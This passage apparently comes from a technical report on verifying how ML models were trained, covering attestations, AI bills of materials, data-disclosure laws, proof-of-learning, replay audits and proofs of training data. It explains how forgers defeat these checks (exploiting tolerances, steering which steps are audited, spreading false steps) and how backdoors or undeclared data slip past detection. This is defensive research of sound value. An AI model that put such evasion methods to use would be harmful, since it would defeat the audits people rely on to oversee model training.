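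Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 that contained a suitable file recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. All left out the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), and GGUF has no field for it. By comparison, more than 96% of packages in Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when Debian's testers rebuild them.

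Missing details hinder attempts to repeat the conversion to 4-bit files more than any deep obstacle does. Liu and Tsai tried to repeat it for four repositories that disclosed more than most, but could not reproduce any of the files from the published information alone. They then supplied a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, also specified the number of bits used in each part of the network. After these additions, seven of eight files matched exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

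### Attesting to the training job

A build attestation is a signed statement about how a file was produced, made by the system that produced it. Programmers use build attestations for ordinary software, often following SLSA, a framework that sets levels of security for each step. Google (2023) proposed extending SLSA to machine learning by treating training as the "build" and the training data as a "dependency", like a library that a program needs.

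If the loan company trained its classifier on a cloud provider's service, the service could record the digests of the training program, the data files, any base model and the finished weights, then sign the list. The bank could then check that the digest the lender signed appears among the inputs and that the digest of the finished weights matches the file it downloaded.

This works only if the service records everything the program reads. A dishonest trainer could hide extra loan records inside the program's code or fetch them over the internet during training. The service would have to block network access, and somebody would have to read the code whose digest is on the list.

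It also matters who holds the signing key. An attestation from a separate service can expose a rogue employee who changes the training program. That is a real danger, since ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training run. But if the loan company runs the service itself, it can sign a false list. If an outside provider runs it, the bank has to trust the provider's staff and security, though a processor that signs the statement with its own key can reduce the need for that trust.

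*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that a model's claims about training must pass such checks before the model can move to the next stage towards release. However, Liu and Tsai found that none of the format specifications they examined requires a record of the calibration data used to quantize a model, although the choice of data changes the weights.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system. In 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued that software bills of materials should also cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026, CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries published guidance on what AI bills of materials should contain.

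The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sorts the entries into seven clusters. Three of them bear directly on the loan company's report:

- **Metadata** covers the list itself, including its author, date and digital signature.
- **Models** includes the producer, the digest of the weights, the training methods and any earlier model from which this one was derived.
- **Datasets** includes a digest, the sources, the methods of collection and labelling, the licence, and whether the data are sensitive.

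The other clusters describe the whole system, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. A complete list for Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5 as the earlier model, and a blank in that entry would have been easier to notice than a missing sentence in an announcement. No entry is specifically for consent, though a producer could mention it under collection methods.

The guidance is voluntary and includes no procedure for checking whether an entry is true. Whoever writes a list can be someone other than the producer, and under the guidance they should write "unknown" when they lack information, for example when they cannot hash the model file because they have no access to it. This is better than a guess, but a trainer could also write "unknown" to avoid answering an awkward question.

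The AI entries supplement the general entries for software, which CISA and agencies from many other countries revised in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* confirms that the general entries also apply to AI software.

### Laws that require a description of the data

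The European Union and California both oblige some trainers to publish a description of their training data.

| | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | California Civil Code, section 3111 (AB 2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians and released or substantially modified since 2022 |
| From when | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | 1 January 2026, then before each new release or substantial modification |
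| What | A summary on the Commission's form, covering the kinds, amount and main sources of data | Twelve items about the datasets |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The section names nobody |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The section contains none |

The EU form is the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). The provider first identifies itself and the model and gives the type and overall size of the training data, then describes its sources, such as public datasets, licensed data and websites. datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data site, gives the two starting dates.

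The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models under Article 101 of the Act since 2 August 2026. However, the AI Office is to monitor whether providers fulfil the duty without examining each work in the training data for copyright compliance (recital 108). It can therefore spot a missing or empty summary much more easily than a false one.

AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current text of California's law, which lists twelve items that developers must disclose. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (in ranges, if the developer prefers), the period of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. They also include whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted works, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law exempts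 systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and systems made for national defence that only federal bodies can use.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define the term. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators used this wording to replace a stricter requirement to describe each dataset. The firm asks whether a developer could comply by listing sources without linking them to particular datasets. If so, readers would learn very little. According to the encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, xAI, which makes the Grok models, has argued in court that this vagueness makes the law unconstitutional.

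Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that AB 2013 has no compliance mechanism. A false description might still count as deceptive advertising, which the FTC alleged against IntelliVision, but someone would first have to discover that it was false. Neither law requires the developer to publish digests or signed records that would help them do so.

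Neither duty covers the bank's classifier, which is neither general-purpose nor generative. The bank could still copy California's twelve items into its contract and add the evidence the law leaves out: signed digests from the lenders, a commitment to the dataset before training, and the right to contact borrowers.

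## Checking training by repeating parts of it

A build attestation is only as trustworthy as the party that signs it. If the loan company trained the classifier on its own machines, the bank may prefer to test the training record directly by replay, which means repeating some of the recorded steps and checking whether they lead to the recorded weights. The bank needs the data, settings and checkpoints to do this, so it cannot use replay if it has only the finished model.

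### Proof of learning

Jia and colleagues built a scheme on replay and called it proof of learning. The trainer supplies its training record, with periodic checkpoints, batch lists, fingerprints of the examples and settings. The verifier then works through the record:

1. It checks where the starting weights came from.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, and picks the few largest moves in each pass through the data.
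3. It asks for the examples behind those moves and compares them with the fingerprints.
4. It loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair and repeats the recorded steps.
5. It accepts the record if every result is close enough to the trainer's next checkpoint.

If there are $c$ steps between checkpoints, the last condition is

$$\|W'_{t+c} - W_{t+c}\| \leq \delta$$

where $W_{t+c}$ is the trainer's checkpoint, $W'_{t+c}$ is the verifier's result, and $\delta$ is a tolerance that the verifier sets in advance.

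The first check stops an impostor from passing off a stolen model's weights as random starting weights. If the trainer says it started from random weights, the verifier tests statistically whether each layer's weights look like draws from the stated distribution. The test is sensitive to even brief training. On average, a small image classifier failed it after seven training steps, and a larger one after a single step. But the test would not expose a backdoor hidden in the random numbers, like that of Goldwasser and colleagues.

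If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof of learning, and so does every earlier model it was built from. The longer this chain is, the more likely it is that an honest proof will fail. If each honest proof passes 95% of the time, all the proofs in a chain of five pass only 77% of the time.

The verifier checks the largest weight changes because honest training usually changes the weights in small steps. A forger who takes shortcuts is likely to make larger changes, where errors are also easier to see.

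This selection saves computation but does little to protect the privacy of the data. Suppose the trainer makes 200 passes of 390 steps each and saves a checkpoint every 12 steps, and the verifier checks five moves from one checkpoint to the next in each pass. The verifier repeats 200 × 5 × 12 = 12,000 of the 78,000 steps, or about 15%. Each pass exposes a different 15% of the examples, so after 200 passes the verifier has seen nearly all of them. Even a verifier who repeated only one step per pass would see about 40% of the dataset. A loan company that has promised its borrowers confidentiality might refuse to allow such checks.

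### Why honest replays differ

Replay needs a tolerance because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Most training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different GPU models split the work differently, so two honest parties with the same data and seed can end up with different weights.

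Jia and colleagues measured this noise for ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They expressed the largest error as a share of the distance between two models trained from different starting points.

| What the verifier repeats | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with software settings that reduce randomness | 0.569 |

A verifier who repeated the run from start to finish would therefore get a model almost as far from the trainer's as an unrelated model would be, even with the same starting weights and batches. The software settings helped, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Restarting from the trainer's checkpoints worked better. With roughly one checkpoint per pass, the error stayed below the 0.569 in the table.

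The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest replay and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. The verifier can't check for a match within this tolerance by comparing hashes, because a tiny difference in the weights produces a completely different hash.

### The original security claim

Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a proof of learning costs at least as much as training the model.

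A forger who has stolen the final weights could try to run training backwards from them. Each backward step requires at least one gradient calculation, so it takes at least as much computation as a forward step. Taking fewer, larger steps would save work, but in experiments on a small digit classifier this quickly produced errors that a verifier would notice. The backward runs also ended at weights that failed the test for a random start. Jia and colleagues knew of no way to prove that running training backwards always takes at least as much computation as training forwards, so they stated it as a conjecture.

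The forger could also join two genuine records, one from a short training run and one from fine-tuning the stolen model. The combined record would contain a jump about as large as the distance between unrelated models. A verifier who checked the largest step in each pass would always find this jump, but one who checked the same number of random steps would find it only once in 390 attempts.

These experiments supported checking the largest moves, but a forger who knew how many moves the verifier would check could try to make sure that the largest ones were genuine. Jia and colleagues therefore suggested adding some random checks.

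### How the scheme failed

In 2022 Zhang and others, a different team from the one that criticised membership inference, claimed to have forged proofs with less computation than training takes. Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included all seven inventors of proof of learning, re-examined the claim in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

Fang and colleagues found the earlier attacks much weaker than they had seemed. Zhang's team had described one attack without running it, and Fang's team could not make it work. Another worked only if the checkpoints were far apart and the tolerance was loose. On one image dataset, Zhang's team had used 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 0.1 on the scale in the table above. The verifier should choose these settings, not the forger. When Fang's team made both about ten times stricter, the attack failed.

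However, they then broke the scheme more thoroughly themselves. One attack exploited the fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.008, it needed almost no computation and succeeded even against a verifier who replayed every recorded move. Another exploited the rule for choosing which moves to check. When the verifier checked the five largest moves in each pass, the forger could always ensure that these were genuine, so the false ones went unchecked.

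Fang and colleagues traced the problem to three assumptions in the original scheme:

| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| A fixed tolerance separates honest noise from cheating | False. It ignores how far the weights moved, so it can accept a false move that is small enough. |
| If the largest moves are genuine, so are the rest | False. The forger can influence which moves are largest. |
| Producing a fully genuine record for stolen weights costs at least as much as training | Unproved. Nobody has found a cheap method or shown that none exists. |

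The first assumption is the easiest to repair. Fang and colleagues scaled the tolerance to the size of each move, which stopped every attack known at the time, including their own. They also proved that a smallest tolerance exists for any chosen rate of accepting honest steps. But nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the trainer's hardware and software. Even with that tolerance, a cleverer forger might get past the check.

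The third assumption leads to an unsolved problem about how neural networks learn, which is whether knowing the stolen weights reduces the computation needed to find a genuine training run that ends at them. Two runs that differ only in their random choices end far apart. For ResNet-20, the distance between the final weights was about 71, while the weights had a length of about 55. A forger will therefore not arrive at the stolen weights by chance and has to use them to construct the run.

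A record can pass the original check even if most of it is invented, so a pass gives the bank very little evidence of what the loan company did.

### The arithmetic of random audits

A trainer cannot influence which parts are checked if the verifier chooses them at random after the trainer has committed to the record. *GOAT* (2020) proposed this for training on rented GPUs, with the checks run in a protected area of the cloud provider's processor. It argued that occasional checks are enough to catch a deviation with high probability.

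How high depends on the number of false steps. Suppose that $k$ steps are false and that the verifier checks each step independently with probability $p$. One false step escapes with probability $1-p$, and all of them escape with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If the verifier checks a random 1% of steps, it has a 1% chance of catching a trainer who falsifies one step. The chance rises to about 10% for ten false steps, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. In general, a verifier who checks a fraction $p$ of steps has a 95% chance of catching a trainer who falsifies about $3/p$ of them, however long the run is. Random audits are therefore likely to catch a trainer who skips work but to miss one who alters only a few steps.

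The formula also assumes that replay always detects a false step. If replay detects one only with probability $r$, then $p$ becomes $pr$. For a forgery within the tolerance, $r$ is zero, so random checking cannot detect it, however many steps are replayed.

It is hard to check training steps independently of each other, because a verifier can start only from a checkpoint and so in practice repeats whole intervals between checkpoints. Suppose that checkpoints are 100 steps apart and that the verifier repeats 1% of the intervals. The verifier has a 95% chance of catching a trainer that spreads 300 false steps over 300 intervals, but only a 3% chance if the trainer packs them into three. Closer checkpoints reduce this problem but take up more storage.

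Some systems try to catch more tampering than random checks would by repeating the steps that look suspicious. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing the fine-tuning of language models, chooses these steps using signals such as sudden changes in the loss. In 200-step runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, the group it ranked as most suspicious contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. Such signals can supplement random checks but cannot replace them.

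### Making replay exact

The tolerance would be unnecessary if an honest replay gave exactly the same weights. To achieve this, Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer calculate with extra digits and round the result after each layer of the network. Rounding removes most of the noise, which is confined to the last digits, but not when a result is about halfway between two rounded values. For example, if the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

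The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded results near a rounding boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way. For results far from a boundary, the auditor has to ignore the trainer's choice. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2, but the auditor would get 1 by copying the trainer's "down".

With this method, the weights matched exactly between every pair of three types of NVIDIA GPU, both when the team trained an image classifier from scratch and when it fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model. Hardly any of the logged choices mattered, since the auditor typically had to correct about 25 values or fewer per step. Yet the compressed log for the image classifier took up about 90 megabytes per step, or about seven terabytes over the full run of roughly 78,000 steps.

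The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. A trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use can try different rounding choices and keep the final model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that this is enough to plant a backdoor, since all of these models come from the agreed data and settings and the trainer can manipulate very few roundings. They leave a full analysis to others.

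A different approach is to make every machine do its arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced a library called RepOps for this purpose, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a version that gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. Other small details must match too. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, for example, so RepOps does the same on every machine. It also supplies its own random numbers, because even GPUs from one maker can produce different sequences from the same seed.

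Exact replay now works on much larger models than the ones Srivastava and colleagues used. *ReplayAudit* reports that 2,100 fine-tuning steps matched bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose that the bank hires an auditor who repeats the whole run and gets different weights. The loan company says that the auditor made the mistake, and a judge cannot afford to train the model a third time. Srivastava and colleagues adapt a method from blockchains that leaves the judge with very little to compute:

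1. The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints and arrange the digests in a Merkle tree.
2. They compare roots. If the roots match, the audit is over.
3. If not, they work down the two trees to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. At each level they need to compare only one pair of digests.
4. The judge takes the last checkpoint on which they agree, repeats the steps to the next one, and sees whose digest is right.

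With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough to find the first one where the trainer's and auditor's results differ. A trainer who refuses to reveal a digest in time loses the dispute, and the process also exposes an auditor who made a false accusation. This only works with exact replay, because any rounding noise would make the trees differ even if both sides were honest.

*Verde* continues the search within the disputed step. The two sides go through the step's individual operations, such as the multiplication of two matrices, until they find the first one whose result they dispute. The judge then has to repeat only that operation.

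Such schemes are called optimistic, because the client accepts the model unless somebody challenges it. A challenge takes a lot of computation, since the auditor has to repeat the whole training run to have anything to compare. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, a client turns to an auditor when it suspects foul play. This works when the model is obviously bad, but a well-made backdoor gives the client no reason to be suspicious. A bank worried about sabotage would therefore have to order some audits even when nothing looks wrong.

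### Repeating steps on several providers

A client that cannot do any training itself can check one cloud provider's work against that of others. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) divide a training run into short sub-runs. One provider does the whole run. The client also sends randomly chosen sub-runs to other providers and measures how much the returned models differ. Honest providers return similar models, but a provider planting a backdoor has to teach its model a second task too, which makes that model differ more from the others.

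The client doesn't need to know what the backdoor looks like. In a test where half of the providers were malicious and each inserted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them. It remained accurate with only three providers. By comparison, Neural Cleanse, a scanner that reconstructs triggers, missed backdoors when the malicious provider used a lower learning rate on the poisoned data.

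The client controls the cost by choosing what share of the sub-runs to repeat. If two extra providers each repeat the same tenth of them, the client pays for 1.2 times the original training. But the method assumes that the providers do not collude and that malicious ones use different backdoors, since two providers with the same backdoor would appear to confirm each other's results. The client also supplies the data, the settings and the starting weights, so the loan company could use the method to check a cloud provider, but the bank could not use it to check whether the loan company had prepared the data honestly.

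### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, give up on catching every false step and try only to ensure that cheating doesn't pay. This takes little checking, because the expected penalty only has to exceed the saving. If the trainer fakes a share $\rho$ of a run that costs $C$, it saves $\rho C$, and a verifier who repeats one randomly chosen stage catches it with probability $\rho$. With a penalty $F$, the condition is

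$$\rho F > \rho C$$

The share $\rho$ cancels out, which leaves $F > C$. A single check is therefore enough to deter any amount of skipped work if the penalty exceeds the cost of the whole run and replaying a faked stage always exposes it. If the run has 200 passes and each is one stage, the check repeats 0.5% of the training.

In Zhao and colleagues' design, checking a run of $E$ passes takes on the order of $1/E$ of the training computation if the trainer puts down a deposit about as large as its reward, and on the order of $(\log E)/E$ without a deposit. The design prevents the earlier forgeries by prescribing the random seeds and allowing only a very small tolerance for rounding differences. Prescribing the seeds also helps the bank, because the trainer can no longer search for a seed that suits it.

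They also consider whether the verifier will do its job. If nearly every trainer is honest, a lazy verifier can approve every record without checking it and will nearly always be right. They propose a "capture the flag" game that pays verifiers for finding planted deviations.

Penalties still do little against a saboteur. Zhao and colleagues treat such attackers separately, as an extension of their design.

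### Two proposals from 2026

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tolerance but applies it to gradients. Training software often scales or caps the gradient before updating the weights, which can hide a manipulation from a verifier who compares only weights. Before the job starts, somebody repeats a short stretch of honest training on different GPUs and records how much the gradients differ. These differences set the tolerance across a range of percentiles, because a single overall distance could miss a large change to a few weights. After the trainer commits to its record, a committee repeats randomly chosen intervals and rejects the record if any interval exceeds the tolerance.

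The team tested five kinds of attack, including dropped data, outdated gradients and calculations with fewer digits than agreed. The hardest test used an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew the limit and tried to change the model's behaviour while staying within it. None succeeded. The same adaptive attack defeated each of three other methods in at least one setting: the original proof of learning, the method of Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, and the data test of Choi and colleagues.

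This is good evidence against the attacks tested, but not proof. Su and colleagues aim to catch only deviations that are visible in the gradients, and exclude attacks on the running averages that many training methods carry from one step to the next. Honest trainers can also fail the check, although the false rejection rate was below 0.5% when the training settings stayed fixed. If that rate applied to each interval, an audit of ten intervals would reject up to 5% of honest trainers.

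*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) lets a scientist check a colleague's training run in two ways. The scientist trains a reference model and compares the gradient statistics of the two runs, then replays ten random 50-step segments. SciCheck measures the error relative to how far the weights moved, much as Fang and colleagues had recommended.

The replays did nearly all the work. They caught every run in which the trainer had tampered with the gradients or the labels, since this affected every segment. The statistics could not distinguish invented stretches from honest ones, because the forger had copied them from genuine training. If a share $s$ of the run is invented, the chance that ten random segments all miss it is at most about $(1-s)^{10}$:

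| Invented share of the run | Predicted to pass the replays, at most | Passed in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

Most of the excess in the first row was due to chance in the random draw, but one case was due to the tolerance. The trainer had stopped a segment after 35 of its 50 steps. The verifier replayed that segment and measured an error of 0.58, which was within the tolerance of 0.65. It had set the tolerance that high because its own honest replays were so noisy.

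Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Their protocol doesn't yet require each segment to start where the last one ended, or the final segment to end at the submitted model, so a trainer could submit the record of one run with the model from another. If the verifier announces its choices during training, the trainer can invent everything after the tenth choice without being caught. A trainer who tampers with a single segment is caught only 1.5 to 12% of the time. They also did not test the protocol against records forged to survive replay.

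The schemes differ most in who has to be honest:

| Scheme | Models tested | Cost | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Two image classifiers | Repeating the chosen moves | The verifier |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 million and 117 million parameters | Training takes 1.2–1.4 times as long, and a full audit 1.3–1.7 times | At least one auditor, and the judge |
| *Verde* | DistilBERT and Llama language models | At least twice the original computation, but less than ten times | At least one of the parties that run the program, and the judge |
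| Jia, Wyllie and colleagues | Image and text models | Depends on the share of sub-runs repeated | Some of the providers, and malicious ones must not collude |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not compared here | A small share of training, shrinking as the run gets longer | Nobody, if everyone acts in their own financial interest |
| Su and colleagues | Language, image and diffusion models, including Qwen3 | 14.3% more computation, not counting the calibration | Most of the committee, and whoever sets the limit |
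| Nguyen and colleagues | 100,000 to 500,000 parameters | 1.5–2.3 times a full retraining, mostly for the reference run | The verifier |

A loan classifier may be small enough for the bank to repeat the whole training run instead of checking a sample of steps. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs as long as they used one type of GPU. The bank could specify the type of GPU, the software version and a jointly chosen seed in the contract, then repeat the run and compare digests. This would cost about as much as the original training, but it would reveal even one altered step. Hardly any client could afford to do this for a large language model, and a trainer who altered only a few steps would probably go undetected.

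## Proving which data were used in training

Replay shows that a training record leads to the recorded weights, but it doesn't rule out other records that lead to the same weights. Suppose the loan company trained its classifier on shopping records that it had promised not to use. With enough computation, it might find a second training run that uses only permitted loan records and ends at nearly the same weights. It could then show the bank a genuine record of the second run, and every replayed step would match.

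A proof of training data is a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model's weights. Choi and colleagues, who introduced the term, want it to withstand even a trainer who does a second training run to forge the proof, whereas a proof of learning only has to stop forgers who want to use less computation than training takes.

Their definition requires both completeness and soundness. To achieve this, a protocol needs two properties:

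- **Uniqueness:** the trainer cannot find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights.
- **Faithfulness:** the verifier can detect checkpoints that did not come from training on the declared data.

Replaying the whole training run would largely show whether the trainer reported it faithfully. But this would take too much computing power to do often, since a government that replayed every model's training would need as much as all the developers combined.

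### The protocol step by step

Choi and colleagues combine a fixed seed with cheap statistical tests and a few replays:

1. The trainer hashes every example and combines the digests with a number $r$ of its own choice to get the seed, $s = H(H(d_1), H(d_2), \ldots, H(d_a), r)$.
2. Public random generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The trainer holds back the last examples in that order for validation.
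3. The trainer trains the model, saving a checkpoint after each segment of the data, and gives the verifier the data, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed and the starting weights, and rejects the record if the weights don't match.
5. For each segment, the verifier tests whether the model briefly overfitted to the examples that it should just have seen.
6. The verifier replays the segments that look suspicious, for instance because the weights moved unusually far, and some random ones as well.

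The seed is meant to provide uniqueness. In known forgeries, the forger crafts or reorders examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, which requires knowing the weights when each example is used. Changing one digit in one record changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of all the examples.

Nobody has proved that fixing the seed makes a second dataset impossible to find. Choi and colleagues argue informally that a forger would have to try an enormous number of seeds, because large networks can end up at very many different sets of weights. They note that this argument fails for models with a single linear layer, which reach almost the same weights from any starting weights. If the bank's classifier is a linear scoring formula, a fixed seed therefore gives little protection against a substituted dataset.

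### Testing for temporary overfitting

The fifth step measures how much better the model does on an example $d$ than on the validation examples:

$$M(d, W) = \text{average validation loss} - L(d, W)$$

Suppose the average loss before a segment is 0.50 on both the segment's examples and the validation examples, so $M$ averages zero. At the next checkpoint, the loss is 0.43 on the segment's examples and 0.48 on the validation examples, so $M$ jumps to 0.05. As training continues on other data, $M$ gradually falls again. The jump should be largest at the checkpoint straight after the segment, so it indicates when in training the data were used.

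To check the declared order, the verifier can pick 100 examples from a segment and count how many have a larger jump than the median for the whole training set. If the trainer had used a different order, about 50 would. The chance of 65 or more would be about 0.2%, so a count of 65 is good evidence that the trainer used these examples when it said it did. The test cannot check the order within a segment.

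A variant estimates how many declared examples the trainer skipped. The verifier finds the value below which 10% of the validation examples' jumps fall, then works out what share of the declared examples fall below the same value. If the trainer skipped a fraction $\kappa$ of the segment, then, apart from sampling error,

$$\kappa \leq \frac{\text{share of declared examples below the value}}{\text{share of validation examples below the value}}$$

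If 1% of the declared examples fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about a tenth of them. This is only an upper limit, so a high ratio doesn't prove that any examples were skipped, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to replay.

These tests take little compute because the verifier runs the model on only a sample of the examples. When the verifier samples 1% of the examples in each segment, the tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting replays.

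### What the experiments caught and missed

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 18,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and simulated four kinds of false record:

| What the trainer did | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joined the records of two different runs | The weights jumped at the join, and the later model showed no memory of the data before it |
| Invented checkpoints between the two runs to disguise the jump | The invented checkpoints showed no overfitting to their declared data |
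| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | The estimate of skipped data rose, even at 5% |
| Added undeclared data to one segment: 50% more of the same kind, or 5% more from GitHub | The weights moved further than usual, and replay gave a different result |

The overfitting test detected nothing in the last row, so the verifier has to notice the segment some other way before replaying it. A trainer could make this harder by skipping some declared examples to make room for the undeclared ones, which would keep the change in the weights normal.

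Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and so cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. Those are two of the main reasons a client would want to know about the data, so the protocol is more useful for checking the overall makeup of a model's training data than for ruling out particular items.

The overfitting test also has limits. The estimate of skipped data was loose for a model with 70 million parameters but tight for those with 410 million and 1 billion, and the overfitting became fainter near the end of training. Models that pass over a small dataset many times, probably including the bank's classifier, may need a different version of the test. The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, because the trainer cannot hash data that do not exist yet. It therefore could not be used to check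 a large part of Cursor's work on Composer 2.

### Who chooses the seed

In this protocol the trainer still chooses $r$, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. This gives it about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and it can get more by making a trivial change to one record. If one seed in a million produces starting weights that suit the trainer, a million tries give it a 63% chance of finding such a seed. Each try takes only some hashing and random number generation, with no training.

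This is still much better than letting the trainer write the starting weights. The backdoor from Goldwasser and colleagues that hides in random weights needs numbers from an altered distribution, and an honest generator would be extremely unlikely to produce them, even in four billion tries.

The bank can take away the remaining choice by supplying part of the seed. The loan company first commits to its data and settings, the bank then sends a random number, and the seed is the hash of both. The loan company now gets one seed instead of choosing from billions. It must commit first because, if it knew the bank's number in advance, it could make small changes to the data until it got a seed it liked.

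If several banks buy the same classifier and don't want to trust one of them to pick the number, they can all take part in a coin-flipping protocol like the one with two hashed numbers. The seed is then random as long as at least one participant chooses honestly and nobody can withdraw after seeing the others' numbers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has a mode in which a public seed completely determines which examples each step uses, so anyone with the data can recompute the selection.

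A trainer who dislikes its seed might falsely claim that the machine crashed and ask for a new seed. Liu and Sharma deal with this by registering one attempt for each random number issued and counting an abandoned run as a failure. This also penalises honest trainers whose machines crash, so a contract would need a rule for resuming from the last checkpoint with the same seed.

### A record of every update

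Liu and Sharma tackle undeclared data by recording every update during training. Their system, Witnesses, runs a program called an attestor alongside the training program on the trainer's machine. The record starts with digests of the starting weights and of the program that performs an update. For each update, the attestor then:

1. records a fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the training method's running averages, and hashes of the batch
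2. records the fingerprint and the hash again after the update
3. draws a random number to decide whether to check this update, with a probability of, say, 1%
4. if the update is chosen, repeats it from the recorded starting point and compares the results
5. signs the entry together with the digest of the previous entry, using a key that it never uses again.

The fingerprint at the end of one update has to match the one at the start of the next, so the trainer cannot insert extra training between two entries. The chain of digests prevents the trainer from removing or changing an entry later.

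The trainer must also be unable to predict the draw in the third step, or it could try slightly different false updates until one escaped checking. The attestor therefore makes the draw after recording the result, and mixes in secret material. Nguyen and colleagues instead base the draw on public randomness that does not exist until the trainer has committed, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. This avoids having to keep a secret on the trainer's machine.

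Witnesses also limits how much the trainer can hide in the training program. It compiles each update into a self-contained program and measures that program's size. Without such a limit, the trainer could store an undeclared dataset in the code and still report the batches truthfully.

### Fingerprints of weights and data

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the attestor first compresses them. It multiplies each matrix of weights $\theta$ by a fixed, narrow matrix $Q$ with random entries and perpendicular columns of length one:

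$$R = \theta Q$$

If $Q$ has $l$ columns, each row of weights shrinks to $l$ numbers. In a simplified example with $l = 1$, the record holds only the sum of each row. Changing one weight changes the sum, so a trainer can keep it the same only by changing at least two, for example by raising one by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1. Liu and Sharma prove that, for general $l$, a change to a row must alter at least $l+1$ weights to leave its fingerprint intact. The verifier can later apply $Q$ to the finished model and look for the result in the record.

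A verifier can use the data hashes to check whether the trainer used a certain passage (a membership query) or did not use it (an exclusion query). The attestor hashes every run of $L$ consecutive tokens in each batch, so the verifier can hash the passage and search for it. A complete record gives an exact answer, whereas membership inference can only estimate it from the model's behaviour. A publisher could check for its articles, and a testing organisation for its exam questions.

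The answer applies only to the exact wording, as with proofs that a record is absent from a Merkle tree. If the trainer paraphrases an exam question, or changes one token in every run of $L$ tokens, none of the hashes will match.

The verifier reads the record from start to finish and checks the signatures and fingerprints without repeating any training. It needs only a small, constant amount of memory. The trainer's machine carries out the replays, so the party making the claims does most of the computation.

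### Speed and detection rates

Liu and Sharma tested language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of updates checked, training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These measurements covered 100 million tokens, a small part of a full training run. Commercial runs also use far more GPUs, and Su and colleagues warn that exact replay is difficult in highly optimised training systems.

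The team measured detection by substituting, adding and removing training text at different rates. The results closely followed the random-audit formula, and detection was nearly certain at the amounts earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. The record revealed added data, which Choi and colleagues' overfitting test could not do reliably. However, the simulated trainer spread its changes evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random checks.

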